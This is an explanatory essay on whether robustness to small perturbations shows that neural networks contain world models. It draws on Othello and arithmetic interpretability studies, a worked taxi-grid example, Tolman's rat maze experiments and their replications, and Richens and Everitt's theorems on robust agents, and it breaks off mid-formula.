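# Robustness as a test for world models in learned systems

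## What is a world model, and what is a patchwork of heuristics?

A world model is an internal representation of the states of some domain and how those states change, which a system uses to produce its outputs. The domain can be as small as a board game or as large as the physical world. People seem to have such models. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes because a child may follow it. Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about whether neural networks have world models and how to tell. A network that answers well may have a coherent model of its domain, or it may have learned many separate rules of thumb that happen to cover the questions people ask. One common way to distinguish these is to change the task slightly and see whether the network still answers well.

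### How a transformer learns to predict

The disagreement is about learned models. These are systems, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Many are transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and other large language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of a word, but tokens can also be moves in a game or turns on a car journey. The network converts each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the numbers, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. The network uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token.

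During training, a program feeds the network sequences from the data and scores each prediction against the token that followed. The usual score is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to that token, so a lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.9 gives a score of about 0.1 and a p of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then shifts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what each layer computes) slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats this process many times. It doesn't supply the meanings of the tokens. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, describes a transformer that learned in this way from 20 million games of Othello. Each game was a string of labels such as E3 and D3, with no mention of a board or of two players.

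The training loss depends only on the output, so two networks that give the same probabilities get the same score, however they compute them. Training therefore favours whatever mechanism predicts well on the data at hand. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give an example from tic-tac-toe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. A programmer could write a table listing every possible sequence of moves and the resulting board. The table would never make a mistake, but it would be odd to say it had a model of the game. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) write in *World Modeling in Transformers* that a model's behaviour "underdetermines the mechanisms that produced it".

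Tic-tac-toe has few enough possible games to list in a table, but chess and English have far more possible sequences than a network could store. So a network that does well on sequences absent from its training data must be using a more compact method than lookup, and researchers disagree about what that method is.

### Representing a domain, or covering its usual cases

The state of a domain is everything about the present situation that determines what can happen next. In tic-tac-toe, the marks on the board are enough, since counting them shows whose turn it is. In chess, the pieces on the board are not enough, because a player may castle only if the king and the rook have never moved, and the board does not show that. A state leaves out any part of the past that no longer affects what can happen next, so placing the same noughts and crosses in a different order gives the same state. A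 system with a world model of tic-tac-toe would treat those orders as one situation, whereas the table of move sequences has a separate, unconnected entry for each.

A person's memory of their own home is an example of a world model. It lets them find the kitchen in the dark from any starting point, including a spot in the hall where they have never stood with the lights off. Li and colleagues describe an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. Somewhere between input and output, the network represents the robot's position on a simplified floor plan, which is all it needs to choose the next movement.

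A heuristic is a rule that gives the right output in a limited range of situations without representing the domain as a whole. For example, the spelling rule "i before e, except after c" works for "believe" and "receive" but fails for "weird", and it contains nothing about where English words come from. Learned models readily pick up such rules. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the researchers' collection, photographs of malignant lesions included a ruler more often, and the network learned to use rulers as a sign of cancer. Another group had a language model judge whether one sentence implies another. It scored very well, largely by checking how many words the two sentences shared, but did far worse on pairs where word overlap didn't help.

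A patchwork of heuristics, called a "bag of heuristics" in much of the literature, is a collection of many heuristics that together cover the usual cases but need not agree with one another. For example, a good speller who has never studied etymology relies on dozens of small rules and remembered exceptions, some of which contradict each other.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the mechanism that language models use for sums such as 226 − 68, mainly in Meta's Llama3-8B. They found no counterpart of the column subtraction that children learn at school. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, accounted for most of the correct answers, and many of these neurons responded to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every answer in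 that range. Others respond to other features of the problem. No single neuron singles out 158, but it gets the highest total score because many neurons each raise its score a little. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most influential neurons to some type of heuristic. That figure depends on how loose a match one accepts, and people had drawn up the list of types beforehand by looking at the neurons' patterns. The main finding does not depend on the exact figure. The model is not a lookup table, since it handles sums without storing each one, but it also uses nothing that looks like a general method.

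The two kinds of mechanism can also occur together, so asking whether a network uses a world model or heuristics is imprecise. Li and colleagues allow for networks that use a world model for part of the work and heuristics for the rest, and the Othello transformer may compute its representation of the board using many local rules.

### From Craik's "small-scale model" to learned simulators

The idea of a world model is older than the computer programs now under debate. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that people think by simulating events. A person translates an outside process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. An engineer can thus find out that a bridge design is too weak without sending a train over it. Craik wrote that an organism with a "small-scale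 model" of reality in its head can "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them" and react to situations before they arise.

Craik held that a model must have a similar "relation-structure" to the thing it models, by which he meant that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time. It need not look like the original. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that reproduces the height of the tide by adding up oscillations of different frequencies. He also warned that a working model is an analogy and, because it differs from the original, is "bound somewhere to break down". By that standard, one failure in a test that uses small changes is not enough to show that a system has no model.

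Early AI researchers built their models by hand. Alan Turing's chess program of 1949 kept a model that it updated after every move, as Marcus notes in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that answered questions about blocks on an imaginary table. According to the article, nobody managed to extend such hand-built models to realistic settings, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who declared that "the world is its own best model", had given up on them by the late 1980s.

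The revival came from systems that learn their models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces a line from Craik to Richard Sutton's Dyna (1990), in which an agent learns a model of its environment from experience and uses it to plan. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularized the term "world model" in 2018 with neural networks that learned a compressed version of an environment. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) begins the history with them and omits Dyna, but it describes well how much the term has broadened since. It now also covers programs that generate video or whole explorable scenes.

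As a result, "world model" has two meanings that are easy to mix up. One is a simulator that engineers build to predict an environment. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the system takes a state s and an action a and draws a next state s′ from a probability distribution p(s′ | s, a). Feeding s′ back in with a new action, and repeating this, generates a possible future one step at a time. The other meaning is a representation that may form, without anyone designing it, inside a network trained for something else, such as predicting the next token.

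The designers of a purpose-built simulator know which component does the predicting, and the open question is how accurate it is, whereas for a next-token predictor the open question is whether it contains a world model at all. That question can also apply to a simulator. Li and colleagues point out that a network others call a world model, because it predicts an environment, need not contain one in their sense of a readable internal representation of the state. For example, a video generator might produce convincing frames of a ball rolling behind a sofa without keeping any record of where the ball is. It is less confusing to call the purpose-built system a learned simulator and to keep "world model" for the internal representation.

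Surveys often make a different distinction. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates models for understanding the world from models for predicting its future, and puts Ha and Schmidhuber's purpose-built networks in the first group. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, still calls the concept "loosely defined".

Even internal representations differ in how much they can predict. Mitchell reports a scale proposed by the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas, who uses the solar system as an example. The lowest level is a table of stored answers. Next is a map, which shows which planet is closest to the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can show tomorrow's positions but not what would happen if the Sun were 5% heavier. Predicting that requires a simulation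 of gravity. The claim that a system "has a world model" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which questions the model can answer. The same is true of tests, since an orrery is enough to predict tomorrow's positions, but predicting the effect of a change in the Sun's mass requires a stronger model.

### Evidence from behaviour and evidence from inside

Behavioural evidence shows which outputs a system produces for which inputs. Its value depends heavily on where the inputs come from. The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in the system's training data, and anything outside it is "out of distribution". The skin-lesion network performed well on photographs like those in its training set, and testing it on more of them would only have produced more good scores. Pictures with a ruler beside every harmless mole would have exposed its reliance on rulers.

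A perturbation is a deliberate, controlled change to the input, the course of events, the rules of the task or the system's internal state. Robustness means continuing to give correct outputs under a stated set of perturbations. The set must be stated because a system can be robust to one change and fail under another. Mitchell gives the example of a network that had become skilled at Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bat a ball at a wall of bricks. When researchers shifted the paddle vertically by a few pixels, a change a human player would hardly notice, the network's play collapsed.

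Internal evidence is what researchers can read or edit inside the system. To read it, they use a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a given quantity from the network's activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe for every layer and position in Llama3-8B and found that they could recover the answer to a sum with high accuracy only at the last position, from layer 16 of the model's 32 onward. They used this result to decide where to look for the neurons that produce the answer. But Mitchell warns that a powerful enough probe may work out the quantity itself from whatever the activations contain, in which case its success doesn't show that the network represents the quantity. The network may also make no use of the information a probe recovers when it produces its output.

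Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they edit the network's internal activity and see whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2017, in which a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had a single neuron whose activity tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the experimenters held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. Nikankin and colleagues used a subtler edit. While the model worked on 226 − 68, they replaced the activity of one component with its activity on 21 + 17. If the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose, the component mattered.

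Examining a network's internals can answer questions that its performance leaves open. Leela Chess Zero plays excellent chess, but its moves alone do not show whether its network looks ahead or relies on a large stock of simple rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network represents future moves and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. Such work requires access to the weights, which the makers of many commercial models do not provide, and some idea of what to look for. A behavioural test requires neither, since anyone who can ask a system a question can also ask a slightly altered one.

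That convenience explains much of the appeal of perturbation tests, which draw conclusions about a system's internals from its behaviour under small changes. This inference is not safe in general. Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of a transformer that had failed such tests after training on Manhattan taxi rides, and traced the failures to something other than the garbled map they had seemed to prove.

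## Why should coping with a small change be evidence of a world model?

Perturbation tests rely on a difference in how the two kinds of mechanism store information. A world model stores each fact about its domain once, and every answer that depends on the fact uses that copy. Someone with a good mental map of a city who hears that a bridge has closed doesn't need to learn separately that the drives to the station and the hospital have changed, because both changes follow from the closure.

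A patchwork of heuristics spreads the same fact over many rules, and often no single rule contains it. For example, a commuter might know a city only as a set of memorised drives, six of which cross the same bridge. If the bridge closes, the commuter has no single belief about it to correct and must change the six drives one at a time.

A small change to a domain usually alters one or two facts, but many answers depend on them. A system with a world model can revise those facts and get all of the answers right, including answers to questions it never met in training. A patchwork of separate rules can do this only if every affected rule already gives the right answer in the new situation. Training didn't ensure that, because it scored the rules only on the old situation. So if a system copes across many affected cases, a world model is the likelier explanation.

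Success across many affected cases is stronger evidence of a world model than success in one. Suppose each memorised drive has an 80% chance of happening to suit the changed city, and that the drives succeed or fail independently. One drive would probably survive, but the chance that 12 affected drives all survive is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Real heuristics are rarely independent, since similar rules tend to fail together, so the chance for an actual patchwork of heuristics could be much higher.

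Robustness is also the main practical reason for wanting a world model. Even if heuristics can do the job, Quanta Magazine notes, a consistent street map would let a system find its way around obstructions. Similarly, Mitchell argues in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that if the Othello transformer relies on many local rules tied to the standard 8×8 board, it would be hard to adapt to a 10×10 one. Researchers have also tried to prove that any sufficiently robust agent must contain a world model, but the informal argument is easier to check on an example small enough to write out in full.

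### Three ways to cross a small grid

An imaginary town has nine intersections in three rows. From west to east, the top row is A, B, C, the middle row is D, E, F, and the bottom row is G, H, I. Neighbouring intersections are joined by two-way streets, twelve in all. A taxi can start at any of the nine intersections and go to any of the other eight, which makes 72 possible trips. Three systems can drive all 72 by a shortest route. When several routes are equally short, each system drives east–west first.

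The route list contains 72 complete sets of directions. The entry for the trip from A to H is "east, south, south". The taxi follows these steps in order and keeps no record of where it is.

The turn table also has 72 entries, but each gives only the next turn from one intersection toward one destination. For a taxi at A going to H, the entry is "east". The taxi tracks its position by counting the blocks it has driven in each direction, and it looks up a new entry at every intersection.

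The map is a list of the 12 streets, with a breadth-first search procedure and the same block counter. To plan a trip, the procedure marks every intersection one street away from the start, then every unmarked intersection one street further on, and so on until it reaches the destination. It then traces the route back to the start.

On an ordinary trip from A to H, all three taxis drive through B and E and reach H, so a passenger could not tell them apart.

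Now suppose that a police officer at A sends the taxi south to D, although its first instruction was to go east. This is a detour test, which forces a system off its chosen course and checks whether it still reaches the goal legally. The streets have not changed. The taxi with the route list follows its two remaining steps, "south, south", to G and then off the edge of town. The taxi with the turn table looks up D and H, finds "east", drives to E, finds "south" and arrives. The taxi with the map searches again from D and also arrives.

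In a closure test, by contrast, the domain changes. The town closes the street between B and E and announces the closure before the trip. The route list and the turn table both send the taxi from A to B and then south into the barrier. The map loses one of its 12 streets, and the search procedure finds the route through D.

| System | What it stores | Ordinary trip | Forced detour | Announced closure |
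|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route list | 72 full routes | Arrives | Fails | Fails |
| Turn table | 72 next turns, and the current position | Arrives | Arrives | Fails |
| Map with search | 12 streets, and the current position | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives |

The detour test is easier to pass than it looks. The route list contains a good route from D to H, but it fails because the taxi has no record that it is at D. If the taxi kept track of its position and started a new route from there, it would pass. The detour test therefore mainly shows whether a system keeps track of the state, while the closure test shows whether it stores the streets separately from the routes that use them.

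Repairing the turn table requires changing at least six entries. Only three entries send a taxi into the closed street: the two at B for destinations E and H, and the one at E for destination B. Changing those three alone is not enough. If the entry at B for destination E becomes "east", the taxi drives to C, where the entry for E is still "west", and it shuttles between B and C forever. If the entry at B becomes "west" instead, the taxi shuttles between B and A in the same way. The other three entries that must change don't send a taxi into the closed street themselves, but they worked only while it was open.

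A tester who averages over all 72 trips would give the route list and the turn table a score of 83%, even though neither can cope with the closure at all. The street between B and E lies on only 12 of those trips, and both systems still complete the other 60.

A patchwork can still pass the closure test if it is big enough. A programmer could prepare a separate turn table for each of the 12 possible single closures, adding 864 entries, and the taxi would handle any of them without a map. Preparing for every combination of closures would take 4,096 tables with 294,912 entries, whereas the map has only 12 streets. A computer could easily store that many entries, but the same approach would be infeasible for a real city. Mitchell guesses that people form compact models partly because they have so little working memory, and that large neural networks are under less pressure to do so because they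 can hold enormous numbers of specific rules. The argument from shared facts is therefore weakest for systems that have a lot of storage and whose training data already covers many disruptions.

### How much a pass is worth

Passing the test is evidence for a world model only to the extent that a patchwork would have failed it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much this matters. The numbers that follow are invented.

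Suppose that a researcher thinks it equally likely that a system has a world model and that it has a patchwork. Systems with a world model pass a certain test 90% of the time, and systems with a patchwork pass it 10% of the time. The probability that the system has a world model, given that it passed, is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

The pass has moved the researcher from 50% to 90%. Now suppose that patchworks pass the same test 60% of the time. The calculation becomes

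0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6.

The system has done exactly as well as before, but its success is now worth only ten percentage points.

A sceptic who started at 10% would also become more confident, but would reach only 50% after a system passed the more discriminating test. The same formula applies to failures. A failure lowers the even-odds researcher's estimate to 10% if the pass rates are 0.9 and 0.1, and to 20% if they are 0.9 and 0.6. A failure on the second test is therefore more informative than a pass.

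The hard part in practice is estimating how often a patchwork would pass. On the grid, this depends on the patchwork, since the route list never gets through the forced detour described above and the turn table always does. A tester who considered only the route list would treat success on the detour as strong evidence for a map, and would be wrong if the system used the turn table. Psychologists have argued about this kind of mistake for decades, mostly in research on rats.

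### Tolman's rats

In the first half of the twentieth century, many American psychologists held that a rat in a maze learns a chain of responses to stimuli, such as turning left at a certain corner. Edward Tolman thought that the rat learns where the food is. Both theories predict that a trained rat will run quickly along the route it knows, so this behavior doesn't show which theory is right. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of the controversy, quotes three explanations that Tolman and his colleagues considered for what a rat learns. The rat might prefer paths with a certain look, have a habit of turning right at the choice point, or head for a place.

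Tolman and Charles Honzik reported one of the best-known tests in 1930. Rats could reach food by three routes of different lengths, and the short and middle routes joined before the food and shared their last stretch. The rats learned to prefer the shortest route that was open. Then the experimenters blocked the shared stretch. A rat with three separate habits should back out of the short route, try the middle one next and run into the same block. Most of the rats took the longest route instead, as if they had inferred that the block closed both shorter routes. Psychologists call this a detour task, but it corresponds to the closure on the grid, because the maze had changed.

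In *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011) point out that an animal which stores its routes independently of one another is not guaranteed to solve such a task. Their simulated rat merges its routes into one network of places and connections. A signal spreads through the network from the goal, weakening with each step, and the rat uses it to find the shortest path. This is breadth-first search again, carried out by model neurons. The simulation shows that a shared map would be enough to produce the behaviour, though real rats may do it some other way.

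Success can also come from practice. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, a review of detour studies in many species, notes that most of these studies test the same animals repeatedly and that several found improvement over trials. An animal that succeeds on its tenth attempt may have learned a new habit, so the evidence about what it already knew comes from its first attempt after the change.

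The shortcut experiment came 16 years later. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, began by admitting that Tolman's theory had been hard to tell apart from its rivals. If "the rat expects food at this location" means only that a hungry rat will run down the path it was trained on, then "expectation" is just another name for a response habit. They proposed a new definition that includes a perturbation. A rat expects food at a location if, when its usual path is blocked and other paths are open, it takes the one that points straight there.

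They compared the rat with a person who reads a sign saying there is bread in the kitchen. If the person knew the kitchen only as the end of the paths they had walked, they would be helpless when those paths were blocked, but most people would find another way.

The experiment used 56 female rats that had practiced on another maze for 18 days. In training, each rat ran across a round table and into a walled alley, then turned left, right and right again onto a long path that ended at the food. A 5-watt lamp just behind the food box was the only light in the room. By the fourth day each rat had made the full run five times.

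On the fifth day the experimenters blocked the end of the alley and removed the path beyond it. They attached 18 new paths to the table, radiating outward 10 degrees apart. The six on the far left were shorter because the room was too small, so they left these out of the count. They rotated the table top between rats so that no rat could follow another's scent. Each rat had six minutes to choose a path and run to its end.

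Three rats never chose a path. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) took path 6, which ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. If the rats had chosen at random among the 12 long paths, each path would have drawn four or five rats. The two paths closest to the old alley, which a simple response habit would favour, together drew only 9% of the rats. Path 1, on the far right, was the second most popular, with nine rats. Tolman and colleagues thought this might be because there were no paths beyond it. They also thought that the rats that missed the shortcut had not had enough training.

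Tolman's 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" used the result as evidence for what he now called a cognitive map. Many readers treat the article as an early step from the study of behaviour to the study of mental representation, but Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that this reading badly distorts it.

### The lamp above the food

The lamp stayed in place during the test, so a rat with no map could have found the right direction by running towards the light. Tolman and colleagues anticipated this objection. In training, the rats had faced the light head-on as they ran down the last path, while a rat on path 6 saw it at an angle of 50 degrees. If the rats were following a light that merely looked similar, they should also have often taken paths 5 and 7, where the angles were 40 and 60 degrees, but only five rats took either path.

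That reply creates a new difficulty, which Gentry, Brown and Kaplan raised in 1947. Paths 5 and 7 also pointed close to the food, so rats using a map should have clustered around path 6 rather than choosing it so exactly. Either the rats could very precisely distinguish identical-looking paths 10 degrees apart, or the peak in choices at path 6 was partly luck.

Later results suggest that the original finding was due to luck, or at least to something peculiar to that experiment. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, reviews the attempts to repeat it. Gentry and his co-workers used the same maze and procedure, except that all 18 paths were full length. None of their rats took path 6, and 37.5% took one of the two paths beside the old alley. After nine more training runs, still no rat chose the shortcut. In 1958, Birch and Korn kept the short paths and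 also failed to reproduce the result. As far as Kim knows, neither Tolman's publications nor psychology textbooks mention either study.

A 1967 experiment by Young and others, which Kim also describes, points to another mechanism. They lit the maze from within and sealed it so that the rats could not see out. The rats still tended to go right, towards where the food had been, which was consistent with Tolman's account. However, the training route had two right turns and only one left, and when the researchers added a left turn to balance them, the preference disappeared.

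People don't do much better than rats. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, rebuilt the maze in virtual reality for 60 participants, who made seven training trips to find a packet of crisps. In the group that saw a light above the goal in both training and testing, the shortcut was the most popular choice, though only 4 of 20 people took it. Without a distinctive light, only one of 20 took it, and the typical choice was next to the old corridor. When the experimenters moved the light for the test, the shortcut was no longer the most popular choice, but people did not simply follow the light to its new position, so they were not using it only as a beacon to head towards.

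Most participants could nevertheless draw a fairly accurate plan of the maze afterwards. A rater who did not know which group each participant belonged to gave 72% of the drawings one of the top two marks on a five-point scale. The drawings were about equally good in all three groups, and people who drew better plans were no more likely to choose the right path. Wilson and Wilson suggest that the participants worked out the plan only when someone asked for it and had used something else to choose a path. Walking with a handheld controller also gives a poor sense of distance, which may have made the shortcut harder than it would be on foot. Still, many of those who failed had a usable map or could quickly produce one, which makes it hard to infer from a failed test that someone has no map.

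### Bennett's objection

Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps?*, extended the complaint about the lamp to the whole field. The standard account by then was John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel's 1978 theory, which contrasts a map with a route. A route is a sequence of landmarks to approach in order, and it easily fails if some of them disappear. A map still works when a few landmarks are lost, and it lets the animal approach the goal by different paths, including ones it has never taken. O'Keefe and Nadel's criterion for a map was thus a form of robustness, and the accepted sign of it was an animal taking a new shortcut.

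Bennett named three simpler explanations that an experimenter must rule out before a shortcut counts as evidence. The shortcut may not be new, because a wild animal could have travelled it before anyone was watching. The animal may be using path integration, keeping a running total of the distances and directions it has moved, as the taxis on the grid count blocks, which requires no memory of landmarks. Or it may recognise a familiar landmark near the goal from an unfamiliar angle, walk towards it and finish the journey as usual.

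Some famous results looked weaker after this. In 1986 James Gould reported that honeybees trained to feed at two sites flew directly from one to the other. Several groups either failed to reproduce the flights or succeeded only when prominent landmarks were visible on the far side. In a study by Emil Menzel, an experimenter carried a chimpanzee around an enclosure while hiding food, and the chimpanzee later collected the food by shortcuts instead of retracing the original path. It may just have headed for landmarks it knew. Bennett found no claim, for any species including humans, in which the researchers had excluded all three alternatives. He concluded that nobody had shown any animal to have a cognitive map in this sense and that scientists should stop using the term.

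Part of the disagreement was about the definition of a cognitive map. The psychologist Randy Gallistel defined it as any record of the geometry of the surroundings that an animal uses to plan its movements. By that definition, an animal that follows routes has a cognitive map even if it never takes a shortcut. Bennett thought this made it too easy to claim that an animal has a map, though he liked Gallistel's proposal to test animals against precise geometric predictions.

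Other researchers kept the idea. Sherry's *Middle-Scale Navigation* (1996) introduced a set of papers that included Bennett's rejection alongside new proposals for how cognitive maps work in behaviour and in the brain. Neuroscientists also had evidence that Tolman lacked. Martinet and colleagues recount that recordings from freely moving rats had revealed neurons in and around the hippocampus that respond to the animal's location or head direction. These cells suggest that the brain represents position, but this is compatible with path integration and does not show that the animal plans with a map. Wang and Spelke (2002), in *Human spatial representation*, were closer to Bennett, arguing that animals, including people, navigate mainly by momentary representations centred on their own bodies rather than by enduring maps.

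The most direct reply to Bennett is a 2020 study in which Harten and others reported that bats can fly home in a straight line along what appear to be truly new shortcuts. Kim cites this study against Bennett's conclusion but adds that the bats might have used a landmark the researchers did not know about.

Critics can nearly always raise that last reservation, which is a reason not to treat Bennett's standard as all or nothing. His objection defeats the claim that any of these experiments had proved that an animal has a map. A shortcut can still be some evidence of a map, and its strength depends on how often an animal without one would take the same path. With a lamp shining above the food, such an animal could take it quite often. A bat without a map would presumably do so less often when crossing open country with no known landmark near the goal, so the bat's shortcut is stronger evidence.

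## Do mathematical results show that robust systems must contain world models?

Critics of the animal experiments could nearly always suggest a mechanism that nobody had ruled out. A proof that a system must have a model of its domain to cope with enough changes to it would rule out every patchwork at once.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that any agent that adapts to a sufficiently large set of changes must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. This seems to show that robust systems must contain world models. How much it helps with perturbation tests depends on how large the set of changes has to be and on what it means to have "learned" a model.

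### Causal models, interventions and regret

A causal Bayesian network is a set of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes. For example, in a network for two diseases, X and Y, each variable is 1 if a patient has the disease and 0 if not. An arrow X → Y means having X changes the chance of getting Y.

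The arrows matter when someone intervenes. The notation do(X = 0) means forcing X to be 0, for instance by curing everyone of that disease. This changes how many people have Y if X causes Y, but not if Y causes X. Records of untreated patients generally can't show which is true, because the same frequencies fit an arrow in either direction.

A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to 0 or adding a constant to it. A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random, with stated probabilities. The agent may observe some of the variables before it makes a decision. It then receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into decisions. Regret, written δ, is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's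 policy.

Richens and Everitt proved three theorems about an agent that has a policy π_σ for every mixture σ of local interventions:

- **Theorem 1.** If every π_σ is optimal, then the policies together determine the arrows and the probabilities for all variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility.
- **Theorem 2.** If every π_σ has regret of at most δ, then the policies determine an approximate model. Its probabilities differ from the true ones by at most γ(δ), where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly while δ is small. The approximate model may lack some arrows that represent weak effects, but it contains no false ones.
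- **Theorem 3.** Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out an optimal policy for every such change, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are off by a small amount ε, the regret grows linearly in ε.

### Recovering a model from a doctor's choices

The proof of Theorem 1 is a procedure for extracting the model from the agent's decisions. An observer mixes an intervention with unknown effects with one for which the best decision is obvious, and varies the proportions until the agent's choice switches. At that point the two decisions have the same expected utility, which gives an equation for one unknown probability.

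Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a painkiller to patients who may have one or both of two diseases, X and Y, that nobody can observe directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the painkiller's side effects reduce utility by 1 unit, and that it relieves 4 units of pain in a patient with X, 5 in a patient with Y and 9 in a patient with both. Half of all patients have X. Since X causes Y, 80% of the patients with X have Y, compared with 60% of the others. The doctor knows all this and always decides optimally. The observer knows only the size of the painkiller's benefits and side effects.

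Let p be the unknown probability that a patient has Y after an intervention that removes X from everyone. In a ward of such patients, the painkiller brings an expected relief of 5p. In a second ward, where treatment has removed both diseases, it brings no relief, so the doctor should withhold it. The observer tells the doctor that a patient comes from the first ward with probability q and otherwise from the second. Prescribing has an expected utility of 5pq − 1 and withholding has 0, so the doctor switches where 5pq = 1. If the observer sees the switch at q = 1/3, then p = 0.6.

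The remaining numbers come from three more interventions, each mixed with the ward where nobody has either disease. In every case the switch comes at q = 1/(expected relief).

| Intervention | Expected relief | Doctor switches at | Observer concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has X | 5 × P(Y = 1) | q = 1/3 | P(Y = 1) = 0.6 |
| Everybody has X | 4 + 5 × P(Y = 1) | q = 1/8 | P(Y = 1) = 0.8 |
| Nobody has Y | 4 × P(X = 1) | q = 1/2 | P(X = 1) = 0.5 |
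| Everybody has Y | 5 + 4 × P(X = 1) | q = 1/7 | P(X = 1) = 0.5 |

Changing X changes the frequency of Y, but changing Y does not affect X, so the arrow runs from X to Y. The observer has now worked out the whole network without seeing a case of either disease. For larger networks, the procedure starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes.

The example also shows why a doctor with the wrong model must make mistakes. Suppose a second doctor knows the frequencies of both diseases perfectly but thinks that Y causes X. Among untreated patients without Y, one third have X, so this doctor would expect one third of patients to have X after treatment had removed Y. The true figure is one half. The doctor would therefore estimate the expected relief as 4/3 instead of 2 and withhold the painkiller for any q below 3/4, which is the wrong decision when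 q is between 1/2 and 3/4.

The extraction is less precise if the doctor is not perfect. Suppose the observer sees switches at 1/3 and 1/8 as before, but knows only that the doctor's regret never exceeds 0.1. The frequency of Y could then be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.66 when nobody has X, and from 0.64 to 0.96 when everybody does. These ranges overlap, so the observer can no longer be sure that X affects Y. For this reason, the causal graph recovered under Theorem 2 can omit a weak arrow.

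Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments of this size, each with one variable causing the other. Even when they allowed the agent a regret of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the right direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How many changes the agent has to withstand

The theorems require good decisions under every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables that the agent can't observe. A variable with two values has four local interventions: leave it alone, set it to 0, set it to 1, or swap the values. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, not counting mixtures.

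An ordinary perturbation test makes a few changes and scores the answers, which can prove little. In the doctor example, the expected relief in the table's four wards is 3, 8, 2 and 7 units, and giving the painkiller subtracts only 1, so prescribing is right in all four. A doctor who knows nothing about either disease and gives everyone the painkiller would get a perfect score. That doctor makes mistakes only in some of the mixtures and in the ward where nobody is ill, so a tester who tried only the four wards in the table would miss them. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of changes still requires some causal knowledge, but they did not prove how much.

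They also assume that the agent knows which change has occurred, as a taxi driver does when the town announces a closure. The conclusion still holds for agents that cope without being told, since they could ignore the announcement.

Another assumption, more important for navigation, is that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Classifying a photograph satisfies this condition, but driving a taxi doesn't, because each turn changes the taxi's location. Richens and Everitt think they could extend the proof to such cases, but their 2024 theorems do not cover them.

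The remaining conditions are mild. At least one change to the environment must alter the best decision, since otherwise an agent could be robust by always doing the same thing. The theorems also hold only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as those where a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average. An agent that maximises average utility would not reveal such a variable through its choices.

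### Agents that can reach many goals

A later theorem covers decisions that change the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that receives a goal and then acts step by step. The goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. It may also offer a choice between several sequences. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

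The proof again relies on a switch in the agent's choice. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with unknown probability P. The observer asks the agent to press it 100 times, returning to the button after each attempt, and to bet with its first action on whether the door will open more than k times or at most k times. As k increases, a competent agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" near the median number of openings. If it switches at around k = 30, P is about 0.3.

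For an agent whose chance of success on every goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, the error in the recovered estimate P̂ satisfies

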